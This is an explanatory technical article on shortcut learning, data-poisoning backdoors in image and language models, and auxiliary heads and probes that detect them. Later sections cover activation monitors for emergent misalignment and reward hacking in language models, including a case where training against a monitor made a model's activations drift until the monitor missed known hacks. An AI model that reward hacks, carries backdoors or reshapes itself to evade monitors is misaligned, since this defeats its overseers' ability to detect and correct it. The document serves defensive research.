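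$$f(v_s) \propto t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n}, \qquad f(v_c) \propto t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}$$

For the waterbird class, $n_+$ is the number of waterbirds on water, $n_-$ the number of landbirds on water, $n_c$ the number of waterbirds in total, and $n$ the number of photographs. The squared lengths measure how strongly each feature appears in the input.

Suppose that 475 of 500 waterbirds and 25 of 500 landbirds are on water. The count is 450 for the water (475 − 25) and 500 for the bird, so the bird's contribution would grow slightly faster if both features were equally strong. If the water is twice as strong, its contribution grows 3.6 times as fast as the bird's (2² × 450 against 500). A trigger that appears in only ten photographs, all with the same label, would have to be about seven times as strong as the bird for its contribution to grow as fast, since 7² × 10 is 490.

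Yang and colleagues define simplicity differently from Shah and colleagues. They call a feature simple if its noise is small relative to its strength, a ratio they write as $R = \sigma/\|v\|$. This ratio governs a slightly later stage of training. At that stage, if the minority groups are small, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples. With $R_s = 0.05$ for the water and $R_c = 0.5$ for the bird, that is 0.14, compared with a label of 1. But even in this model, simplicity doesn't guarantee early learning, because the initial rate of growth depends on a feature's strength and frequency. A faint, rare and perfectly consistent mark is simple by their definition but slow to learn.

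Networks tend to learn common shortcuts early in training. When Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, where most examples of each digit had the same colour, colour almost entirely determined the output up to the second pass through the data. Sagawa and colleagues' short Waterbirds run fits this pattern.

The evidence on backdoors is mixed. Tang and colleagues describe earlier work which found that language models, when fine-tuned, first learn only the original task and pick up the backdoor in a later, overfitting stage. The defence in that work was to confine training to the first stage. This order is the reverse of the timing claim, at least for the main head.

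This need not rule out using an auxiliary head, however. A capable language model fine-tuned on an ordinary task can lower its loss quickly without using any trigger. A shallow head that can't do the task can't lower its loss that way, so the trigger may be the first thing it learns. For a method that reads the head, the relevant comparison is between what the head learns early and what it learns late, regardless of the order in which the whole network learns.

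### Can a shallow classifier read them?

Tang and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They poisoned 5% of a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. In one version the trigger was the meaningless word "bb", and in the other it was rewriting the sentence in the style of the Bible. They froze RoBERTa and trained a classifier with one transformer layer and one fully connected layer on the activations of one RoBERTa layer at a time.

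With both triggers, the classifier's loss on layers 0 to 4 was extremely low for poisoned sentences and much higher for clean ones. With the word trigger, classifiers on layers 1 and 4 had already fitted the poisoned sentences after 300 training steps. At 32 sentences a step, that is 9,600 sentences, of which about 480 would be poisoned. Tang and colleagues explain this with earlier probing studies, which found information about words and phrases mostly in a language model's lower layers and information about meaning mostly in its higher ones. A classifier can spot "bb" from word-level information alone, but it needs information about meaning to judge a review.

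The result supports the depth claim only in the sense that a classifier can read the trigger from shallow features that RoBERTa already had. RoBERTa was frozen and never learned the backdoor, so the experiment can't show where a network stores a shortcut that it learns. The gap also exists because the head both succeeds with triggers and fails with ordinary sentences. On a task that a few keywords can settle, the head would fail less with ordinary sentences, so the gap would probably shrink.

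The evidence on networks that did learn the shortcut comes from images. Murali and colleagues added a white patch to the images of Japanese characters, in a different place for each of the ten classes, and trained a VGG16, a standard 16-layer image network. Average prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network scored about 8% on the original characters, slightly worse than guessing, while a network trained without the patch scored about 98%.

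They also studied a naturally occurring shortcut. In chest X-rays, a drain is often visible in patients already being treated for a collapsed lung, so its presence predicts the diagnosis. A 121-layer network distinguished sick patients from the same group of healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.94 when the sick patients had a drain and 0.74 when they didn't. Average prediction depth was 53 when every sick patient had a drain and 75 when none did. After the first pass through the training data, the prediction depths of individual images already clustered at layers 4, 40 and 88. The clusters at 4 and 40 hardly changed afterwards, and maps of the image regions the network used highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The cluster at 88 grew as the network learned the difficult images.

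This is good evidence on real data for both the timing and the depth claims, but a single head near the input could miss whatever the network determines at layer 40, which is a third of the way in.

### Different shortcuts, different depths

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared shortcuts of different shapes. They trained ResNet-18 networks to detect collapsed lungs in 2,914 chest X-rays, and added an artificial mark that matched the diagnosis perfectly. The mark was either faint random noise over the whole image or a small square, in a fixed or random place. They also trained a network on the unmarked images. In the test images, the mark was equally common in both classes.

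After training, they attached a linear classifier to each intermediate layer and measured its confidence as the distance of its output from 0.5, so that an output of 0.9 counts as 0.4. With the noise, confidence was far above the comparison network's in the earliest layers. With the squares, there was no large excess until the later layers. Boland and colleagues give these results as curves, without a value for each layer, but they do give figures for how much each network relied on its mark. They compared the share of sick patients the network detected when the mark agreed with the diagnosis and when it didn't:

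| Mark | Gap in detection rate | Layers with clear overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 1.000 | Earliest |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.000 | Later |
| Square in a random place | 0.991 | Later |

A gap of 1 means the network found every sick patient when the mark agreed and none when it didn't. So all three networks had learned almost nothing but the mark, yet only the noise was obvious near the input. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise is a low-level feature that takes very little processing to recognise, while a square takes more.

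The classifiers may also account for some of the difference, because each one averages a layer's activations over the whole image before classifying. If a filter's output rises by 1 wherever the mark is present, noise covering the whole image raises the average by 1, but a square covering 1% of the image raises it by only 0.01. The shallow layers could therefore have contained clear information about the square that the averaging diluted. A head that keeps track of position would be a fairer test. The same concern applies to heads designed to catch small triggers.

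The signal can also disappear because the network relies less on the shortcut. Boland and colleagues trained a larger network, DenseNet-121, and used a validation set to decide when to stop. Overconfidence was pronounced when the mark was correlated with the class in the validation set as it was in the training set, but much weaker when the mark appeared equally often in both classes. They think the balanced set stopped training before the network came to depend fully on the mark, in which case the weak signal correctly reflected a weaker dependence.

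In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (2024), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li found the clearest signs of backdoors deeper still. They ran six attacks on two kinds of network and two datasets, one of small everyday images and one of traffic signs. At each layer, they averaged the activations of clean images from the attacker's target class and measured how closely clean and triggered images matched that average. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The two groups differed most at a layer in the second half of the network, which they call the critical layer. Its position varied from case to case, and it was not always the last layer before the output. On traffic signs, with the corner-patch attack of Gu and colleagues, clean and triggered images had become similar again by that last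 layer.

The biggest jump in similarity among clean images from one layer to the next identifies the critical layer, and the detector uses that layer and the two before it. On the everyday images, it caught 98.09% of triggered inputs on average and wrongly flagged 1.34% of clean ones. On traffic signs, the figures were 100% and 5.92%.

Cosine similarity measures something different from what a trained head can read. Suppose that a shallow layer has 1,000 activations, all equal to 1 for a clean image, and that a trigger raises one of them to 6. The cosine similarity between the two lists is

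$$\frac{999 + 6}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{999 + 36}} \approx 0.988$$

The images look almost identical by this measure, but a head that puts its weight on that one activation separates them perfectly. Jebreel and colleagues identified the layers where the trigger most affects the overall activations. A defender who compares activations without training a head should therefore look at deeper layers, though a trained head may still detect the trigger in earlier ones.

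### Heads that the backdoor did not fool

The result that seems to contradict Tang and colleagues most directly comes from Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*. They studied a VGG-16 with a backdoor. It had learned to classify any small image with a white square in the bottom right corner as a dog. Clean accuracy was 92%, and the network labelled 98% of triggered images as dogs. They froze it and trained six heads at increasing depths, each with a pooling step and a single fully connected layer. The fourth head, about 60% of the way through the network's computation, still classified 87% of triggered images correctly. The fifth got 76% right, the sixth 38% and the main head 12%. (Some of that 12% would be actual dogs.)

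Tang and colleagues' shallow heads learned the trigger almost immediately, while these shallow heads did not use it. Whether the two results conflict depends on which data the heads were trained on. A head's weight on the trigger square changes only when it trains on images that contain the square. A head can therefore learn the trigger from poisoned data, but a head trained on clean data will not use it, even if the layer encodes it perfectly.

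Tang and colleagues trained their heads on poisoned data. Kaya and colleagues write only that they used "the training set", and don't say in the main text whether it included poisoned images. Clean data seems more likely, because a white square in a fixed position is a very easy trigger to detect, and shallow heads trained on it would probably have responded to it. In Murali and colleagues' experiment, a single layer was enough to recognise such a square, although theirs was in every image, which made the network more likely to learn it. If Kaya and colleagues' heads did train on clean images, the two results are compatible. The trigger was detectable near the input, but the trunk turned it into evidence for "dog" only in its later layers. Heads on those layers would respond to the square even if they had never trained on it. This also matches the critical layers of Jebreel and colleagues.

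If the heads trained on poisoned images instead, the result is evidence against the depth claim, because shallow heads could have learned an easy trigger and mostly didn't. To settle this, an experiment could train two sets of heads on the same frozen network, one on poisoned data and one on clean data, and compare their attack success rates layer by layer. The type of head also matters, because a transformer layer can search a sentence for one word and a pooled linear head can't.

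A shallow head trained on poisoned data reveals the poisoning when it predicts the attacker's label too easily, while one trained on clean data is useful when its prediction differs from the main head's. Kaya and colleagues used heads trained on clean data and accepted the first prediction with a confidence of at least 0.8. This raised accuracy on triggered images from 12% to 84% and lowered the share labelled as dogs to 17%. A defender who has only the suspect dataset has to use heads trained on that data.

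### Pretrained and untrained layers

RoBERTa's shallow layers were useful because earlier training had already organised them, but many image classifiers start from random weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* that this makes backdoors harder to isolate. They put corner-patch triggers on small images and compared the activations of two ResNet-18 networks. In the network pretrained on ImageNet, activations for the poisoned images gathered in a sparse region fairly far from those for the clean images, whereas in the randomly initialised network they were thoroughly mixed.

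Their explanation is that an attack on a pretrained model adds the backdoor to a network that has already learned to represent clean data, so the backdoor and the ordinary features are separate from the start. Training from scratch has to produce both at the same time. A simpler factor probably contributes too. Random layers mix all the pixels without regard to their meaning, and a small patch changes few of them, so a triggered image stays close to its original.

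The evidence is a pair of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions and keep neighbours together where possible. A trained head may still be able to separate points that are mixed in such a plot, because a single informative activation has little influence on which points are neighbours. Alain and Bengio's result with untrained layers shows that random features can be quite readable, but they may not stay readable during training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeats the experiment with digits and photographs and finds some evidence that strong simplicity bias makes a network lose the random features it started with.

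Zhu and colleagues also found that a small parallel branch, trained from scratch alongside the main network, learned triggers faster in the first few passes and did worse on clean images across five attacks. That branch had its own trainable layers, starting from the input. So the difficulty seems to come from reading an untrained trunk, and a simple path can still learn a backdoor early if it can build its own features. A detached head on a new network can't do this, so it is the riskiest design to adopt from work on pretrained language models.

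### When the simple feature is the right one

Even if all three claims hold, finding an easy feature in a shallow layer doesn't show that it is a shortcut. Ordinary digits have an average prediction depth of 2.2 because they are easy to recognise. Murali and colleagues treat a cluster of shallow predictions as suspicious mainly when the task is known to be hard. A collapsed lung is difficult even for radiologists to see, so a network whose prediction is settled by layer 4 is worth checking for a shortcut. This test relies on outside knowledge of how hard the task should be, and there may be no expert to ask about an unfamiliar dataset.

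A shallow head can also fit far more sound examples than bad ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Kaya and colleagues found that a head only 15% of the way through a clean network's computation classified 24% of test images correctly. These were mostly typical members of their class, with the subject in plain view. Suppose an attacker poisons 1,000 of the 100,000 training images, and the head fits all of them along with 24% of the rest. Only about 4% of the roughly 24,800 images it fits are poisoned. Discarding them all would remove almost a quarter of the good data, including the clearest examples.

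The first head can also be right when the main head is wrong, as happened on 3% of test images in the same network. In these cases, the deeper layers had detected details that led away from the correct class, such as the exposed top of a banana, which the main head classified as ice cream. Training a network to avoid features that its shallow layers learn easily would make such errors more common. To prevent this, a method needs other evidence that an easy feature is unwanted, such as a few trusted examples in which the feature does not match the label.

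## Reading a shallow head to find suspect examples

The training labels supply some of that evidence. If a head near the input has learned only the background, it will label a waterbird on land "landbird", and anyone who compares its prediction with the label can see the mistake. It will usually also be confident. A simple measure of confidence is the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities:

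$$m = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a margin of 0.9, and probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.1. After training, photographs arrive without labels, so nobody can check for mistakes in this way, but engineers can still compare the predictions of shallow and deep layers. (During training they can also track how quickly each example's loss falls, which is mainly useful for finding poisoned data.)

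### What early layers get wrong

Tiwari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds for one epoch and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. The classifiers on the early layers got nearly all the minority photographs wrong, while the one on the final layer already got far fewer wrong. Mistakes on minority photographs also had larger margins than other mistakes, especially in the early layers. The same patterns appeared on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is the person's gender.

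The method's weakness is low precision. In the experiments, only about 10–20% of the flagged examples belonged to a minority group, and the rest were ordinary examples.

### From mistakes to weights

DeDieR, the method they built on this finding, is a form of distillation, in which a small student network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. For images, the student is a ResNet-18 and the teacher a ResNet-50. The auxiliary head is a small block of convolutional layers, attached on Waterbirds after the first of the student's four stages. Training goes as follows:

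1. Every training example starts with a weight of 1.
2. The student trains for one epoch on a weighted loss.
3. The head trains for one epoch on the student's shallow activations, using the ordinary labels and cross-entropy.
4. The head classifies every training example, and its answers set the new weights.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, for up to 100 epochs on Waterbirds.

An example that the head classifies correctly gets a weight of 1. An example that it gets wrong, with margin $m$, gets

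$$w = \exp(\beta\, m^{\alpha})$$

where $\beta$ sets the maximum weight and $\alpha$ sets how much the margin matters. For Waterbirds, a search over possible settings chose $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4$. A hesitant mistake and a confident one then get these weights:

$$m = 0.1: \quad \exp(4 \times 0.1^{0.05}) = \exp(3.57) \approx 35$$

$$m = 0.9: \quad \exp(4 \times 0.9^{0.05}) = \exp(3.98) \approx 53$$

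Tiwari and colleagues added the margin to make up for the low precision, but it has little effect at these settings. The confident mistake counts only 1.5 times as much as the hesitant one, while even the hesitant one counts 35 times as much as a correct answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the hesitant mistake would have a weight of about 3.5 and the confident one about 44. Yet worst-group accuracy was 89.5% with that value, against 90.3% with $\alpha = 0.05$, and all eight settings they tested fell between 88.9% and 90.8%. On Waterbirds, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which examples the head gets wrong, with little added by how confident it is.

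The weights enter the student's loss as

$$L = \sum_i \left[(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{label},i} + \lambda\, w_i\, \ell_{\text{teacher},i}\right]$$

where $\ell_{\text{label},i}$ is the usual cross-entropy on example $i$ and $\ell_{\text{teacher},i}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In the experiments $\lambda$ was 1, which removes the first term. The student therefore never trained on the labels directly. They affected it only through the head's mistakes, which determined where it had to match the teacher most closely.

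The teacher was a good model to copy because it had been trained with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that uses group labels to reduce the loss on the worst-performing group. Comparing DeDieR with plain distillation, which uses the teacher without the weights, separates the head's contribution from the teacher's. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data. DeTT is an earlier method that copies the teacher's last layer into the student and gives extra weight to examples that a separately trained network gets wrong.

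| Dataset | Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Plain distillation | DeTT | DeDieR | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird; background | 33.8% | 84.9% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair; gender | 44.1% | 84.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments; mentions of demographic groups | 57.5% | 74.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% | 76.7% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another; negation words | 14.1% | 51.0% | 77.9% | 78.9% | 77.7% |

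On Waterbirds, DeDieR gains 56 points over ordinary training, 51 from the teacher and five from the head's weights. The weights add four or five points on CelebA and CivilComments and 28 on MultiNLI. DeDieR's gains over DeTT are smaller, and the 0.1-point difference on CelebA is well within the variation between runs.

Some evidence also supports using a shallow head. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy tended to fall as Tiwari and colleagues moved the head deeper, and their search selected the earliest available position on three of the four datasets.

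DeDieR needs no group labels for the student's training data, but it needs them for a validation set, which Tiwari and colleagues used to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) showed how much these labels can matter. They trained a network for a limited time, collected the examples it got wrong and trained a second network with extra weight on those examples. On Waterbirds, the second network reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy when they tuned the method for the worst group, but only 62.5% when they tuned it for average accuracy. A validation set of 119 labelled photographs was enough to reach 86.9%. However, labelling the groups still required someone to know before training began that the background was a problem.

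### Most flagged examples are ordinary

The low precision is largely a matter of base rates. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the Waterbirds training photographs by group:

| Group | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

The last two groups contain 240 of the 4,795 photographs, or 5.0%. If an early head gets all 240 wrong and they make up 10–20% of its mistakes, it makes between 1,200 and 2,400 mistakes. Flagging those mistakes would then also flag between 960 and 2,160 ordinary photographs, or 21–47% of all the ordinary photographs in the set.

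*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a classifier gives the answer that the background suggests, except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. It then gets a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the majority examples wrong and $1-\varepsilon$ of the minority examples. If the minority makes up a fraction $\pi$ of the data, the probability that a mistake belongs to the minority is

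$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\pi}{(1-\varepsilon)\pi + \varepsilon(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 0.05$, a classifier that follows the background 95% of the time has a precision of 50%. One that follows it 80% of the time flags 192 minority photographs and 911 ordinary ones, so its precision is 17%. That is within the range Tiwari and colleagues found, but this classifier would miss 48 minority photographs, while their early layers missed almost none.

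Liu and colleagues used the mistakes from their network's final layer. Their error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. These made up 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 photographs. The other rates they report imply that the set also held about 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. It therefore caught roughly half of the minority photographs, with only about 140 false alarms. The networks and training times differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison of depths, but it is consistent with the idea that a shallow head catches more of the minority but also raises many more false alarms.

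False alarms do little harm to reweighting. When Liu and colleagues removed waterbirds on water, whose background matches the bird, from their error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. They think this is because only 23% of the training photographs show waterbirds, so extra weight on any waterbird helps to balance the classes. When they replaced every flagged photograph with a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The error set therefore needs roughly the right mix of groups, but it hardly matters which photographs represent each group.

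*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds photographs as the minority groups contain. Rebalancing on its flags still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. The paper concludes that recall, the share of minority examples that the detector catches, matters more than precision for rebalancing. The result comes from one dataset and one random seed, but Liu and colleagues' experiments support the conclusion. Precision matters more to someone who plans to delete the suspect examples, because each false alarm then removes a sound one.

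The average weights in DeDieR show that an imprecise head can still change the balance of the training data. They were 49.0 for waterbirds on land, 39.1 for landbirds on water, 10.6 for waterbirds on water and 3.2 for landbirds on land. (The paper's table attaches the wrong group names to these figures, but the counts beside them identify the groups.) When each weight is multiplied by the size of its group, the share of the total weight held by the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, rises from 5% to 31%. Ordinary photographs still receive most of the weight, but errors on the exceptions now add much more to the student's loss.

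The two papers differ on how often to update the flags. Liu and colleagues found that updating them from the second network's mistakes every 10 epochs gave 77.1% worst-group accuracy, while every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. Tiwari and colleagues update the weights every epoch and credit this for part of their success. The difference is probably due to the depth of the layer whose mistakes are used. Once the second network learns to classify a flagged photograph, the photograph drops out of its error set and loses the extra weight that helped the network learn it. In DeDieR, the early head kept misclassifying many minority photographs throughout training, even as the student's final layer learned to classify them, so those photographs kept their extra weight.

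### Comparing depths after training

A network in use receives photographs without labels, so the main sign of a suspect example is disagreement between predictions at different depths. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Orion*, use this disagreement to detect triggered inputs. They assume that a user has a trained network from an untrusted supplier and a small set of clean images. To monitor the network, the user freezes it, attaches classifiers as probes at evenly spaced layers, and trains only the probes on the clean images for 25 epochs. Each probe shrinks its layer's activations to a 4 × 4 grid and applies a single fully connected layer.

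As in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the shallow classifiers go by the object in the picture and the main head goes by the trigger. Let $F_i(x)$ be the probabilities from side classifier $i$ and $F_n(x)$ those from the main head. The detector computes three quantities:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \|F_i(x) - F_n(x)\|_1, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \left(1 - \cos(F_i(x), F_{i+1}(x))\right), \qquad D = \sum_{i \,\text{disagrees}} \max F_i(x)$$

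$C$ measures how far the side classifiers' predictions are from the final answer, and $S$ measures how sharply the prediction changes from one classifier to the next. $D$ sums the confidence of the side classifiers whose predicted class differs from the main head's. $D$ helps separate triggered inputs from merely difficult images, because shallow classifiers tend to have low confidence on difficult images. The final score is $C + 2S + 6D$.

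Take a landbird with a yellow square and an ordinary but difficult waterbird, with invented probabilities of "waterbird" at each depth:

| Photograph | Side classifier 1 | Side classifier 2 | Side classifier 3 | Main head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird with a square | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 15.1 |
| Difficult waterbird | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 5.5 |

For the landbird, $C$ is 3.6, $S$ is 0.67 and $D$ is 1.7, the sum of the first two classifiers' confidence in "landbird" (0.9 + 0.8). For the waterbird, the three values are 1.9, 0.16 and 0.55. Most of the difference in the final score comes from $D$.

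The detector flags any input that scores higher than 95% of the clean images. Huang and colleagues tested it on 500 clean and 500 triggered inputs at a time, with a clean set 1% of the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it caught 97.8% of images with a white patch in the corner, at a precision of 99.5%. It also caught 98.6% of inputs from an attack designed to make the deep activations of triggered images resemble those of clean ones, while three other detectors caught at most 6.2%. The lowest detection rate was 75.4%, on Tiny ImageNet, for an attack that slightly warps the whole image. When the clean set for CIFAR-10 was cut from 500 images to 50, the detector caught only 33.4% of the patched images.

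Base rates matter here too, because half of the test inputs had triggers. If only 1 input in 1,000 had one, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean inputs would produce about 50 false alarms for every real detection. On the CIFAR-10 patch, the detector's results imply that it rejected about 0.5% of clean inputs, which would still produce about five false alarms per real detection at the same base rate.

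Huang and colleagues also try to recover the correct label by taking the most common prediction among the side classifiers that disagree with the main head. This worked about 80% of the time for the simpler attacks. *TED++* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which triggered inputs start near ordinary classes and move towards the attacker's class in deeper layers.

Disagreement between a shallow classifier and the main head can identify an input worth checking, but it doesn't show which answer is correct. On Waterbirds, a shallow classifier may label a waterbird on land "landbird" because of the background, while the main head correctly labels it "waterbird". For the landbird with a yellow square, the shallow classifier also answers "landbird" and the main head "waterbird", but here the shallow classifier is right.

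A detector that runs after training protects users one input at a time and leaves the backdoor in the network. Finding suspect examples during training is harder because the head is trained on the same data it is used to check, the trunk keeps changing, and there may be no set of examples known to be clean. But every example has a label to check against, and correctly flagging suspect examples can keep the network from learning the unwanted feature.

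### Language models, checkpoint by checkpoint

Researchers have also begun to read language models' activations during training, usually to look for unwanted behaviour in the model rather than suspect examples in the data. The most thorough study so far is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

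The study used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, the original model received system prompts that encouraged the trait and others that discouraged it. The difference between its average activations in the two cases defined a direction. Every 10 steps of fine-tuning, the monitor ran 115 neutral prompts through a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A separate regression model, fitted on earlier fine-tuning runs, converted these seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

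On 468 checkpoints from datasets not used to fit the regression model, the monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and gave 5 false alarms among the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints. The choice of traits also mattered, since a monitor using seven unrelated directions, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9%. Almost half of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were, about two-thirds of the monitor's alarms would be false at the same error rates.

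The monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model's behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a lightweight screen for deciding when to run demanding behavioural tests. An alarm at the same checkpoint is still useful if developers can return to an earlier one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which tested behaviour instead of activations, found that on average 93% of the task learning in its fine-tuning runs came before emergent misalignment appeared.

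When transferred to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint without new calibration and 16.4% of them after recalibration. It also did not work reliably on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and Nghiem and colleagues did not test it on deliberately hidden backdoors.

These readers are probes, not auxiliary heads, because nothing they compute is used to train the model. The layer they read isn't necessarily shallow either. Nghiem and colleagues chose it because changing its activations strongly affected what the model wrote.

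Other studies suggest that earlier warning is possible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that an internal "toxic persona" feature became more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while misaligned behaviour appeared only once that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature therefore gave warning at a lower share of bad data, though not necessarily earlier in a training run. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained coding models on flawed tests and found that the ability to reason about those flaws grew before hacking became frequent. They also tracked this ability in the activations, but their forecasts of later hacking relied on the models' graded answers to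 questions, so it is less clear how much warning the activations alone would give.

When the same probe reads successive checkpoints, any change in its output must come from the model. But *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fixed probes lose accuracy after fine-tuning, while probes retrained on the new activations recover most of the loss. The activations usually still encode the information, but along a different direction. DeDieR avoids this problem by retraining its head every epoch. It can do this because task labels are always available, whereas there are no ready-made labels for a misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet.

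In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had another language model write examples of reward hacking to make up for the lack of labels. They ran this text through a 20-billion-parameter model that didn't yet hack and trained a monitor on its activations at an intermediate layer. They then applied the frozen monitor to a version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning. Of 553 responses, the monitor flagged every one labelled as a hack and 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning related to hacking. Its AUROC on individual tokens (words or parts of words) was 0.995.

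They also used the monitor in training, as an auxiliary head. When its scores only adjusted the reward, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps and the monitor still detected nearly all the known hacks. When they instead penalised high scores directly, letting the gradient flow through the monitor into the model, the model's activations changed so much that by step 720 the monitor no longer detected known hacks.

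## Using a head to remove shortcut features from shallow layers

In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's last experiment, gradients flowed through a monitor into the model, and the monitor stopped working. The feature sieve, also called SIFER, deliberately uses the same kind of gradient. Its head finds features in a shallow layer that predict the label, and then the trunk trains until the head can no longer use them. Tiwari and Shenoy reason that easy features appear near the input, spread through the later layers and keep those layers from learning anything better. If so, removing information about water from the early layers of a bird classifier should push the later layers to use beaks and feathers.

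### Finding a feature, then forgetting it

On most training steps, the main loss trains the network as usual and the detached head learns the task labels from the trunk's activations. At regular intervals, Tiwari and Shenoy freeze the head and train the layers below it with a forgetting loss, which is the cross-entropy between the head's probabilities and equal probabilities for all $n$ classes:

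$$L_f = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_{\text{aux}}(k)$$

With two classes, the loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when the head gives each class a probability of 0.5. If the head gives "waterbird" 0.95, the loss is 1.52, and its slopes with respect to the two scores are 0.45 and −0.45 (each probability minus one half). The trunk then changes so that the head becomes less sure. The loss doesn't use the photograph's label, so a confident mistake causes as much forgetting as an equally confident correct answer.

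Tiwari and Shenoy write the total loss on step $k$ as

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{main}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{aux}} + \alpha_3 L_f$$

where the last term appears only when $k$ is a multiple of $F$, a number between 10 and 90. The steps in between give the head time to find whatever still predicts the label after the trunk has changed.

This formula doesn't show where the gradients stop, so implementing it literally would give a different method. The head's own loss would also train the trunk, which would make the head coupled. The forgetting loss would also train the head, which could then produce equal probabilities by shrinking its weights to zero while the trunk kept the shortcut.

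The head learns the same labels as the main head, and nothing in the forgetting loss distinguishes water from beaks, so the method relies on the head being too limited to detect beaks. A head near the input can use only what a few layers can compute, and a small head can't process that much further. Moving the head deeper or adding layers to it lets it detect more complex features, or even the bird itself if the head is as capable as the rest of the network, and the forgetting step then removes those features too. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore tune the head's position and size, along with $F$ and the weights $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$.

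### Results on photographs

They tested the sieve on ResNet-18 with several photo datasets. BAR shows six human activities. In its training images the background always matches the activity, such as rocks for climbing, while the test images have other backgrounds, such as ice. In CelebA, the conflicting examples, such as blond men, break the link between hair colour and gender. NICO tests animal recognition in some settings missing from the training images. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes whose textures serve as shortcuts, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that ImageNet-trained networks misclassified.

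| Test | Ordinary training | Best other method | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, tuned on familiar backgrounds | 35.32% | 64.40% | 65.75% |
| BAR, tuned on new backgrounds | 51.85% | 69.88% | 72.08% |
| CelebA, conflicting examples | 52.52% | 87.53% | 88.04% |
| NICO | 75.87% | 88.72% | 86.20% |
| ImageNet-9 | 90.8% | 95.70% | 97.78% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 35.97% | 39.98% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, but most of the gains over other methods are small. In the first BAR row, the sieve leads by 1.35 points with a standard deviation of 1.84 across five runs, although the next-best method used a larger network. On CelebA it leads by half a point. Its clearest lead is on ImageNet-A, at four points with standard deviations below one. The sieve also did better on ImageNet-9 itself, so removing easy features did not reduce accuracy on images like those it trained on.

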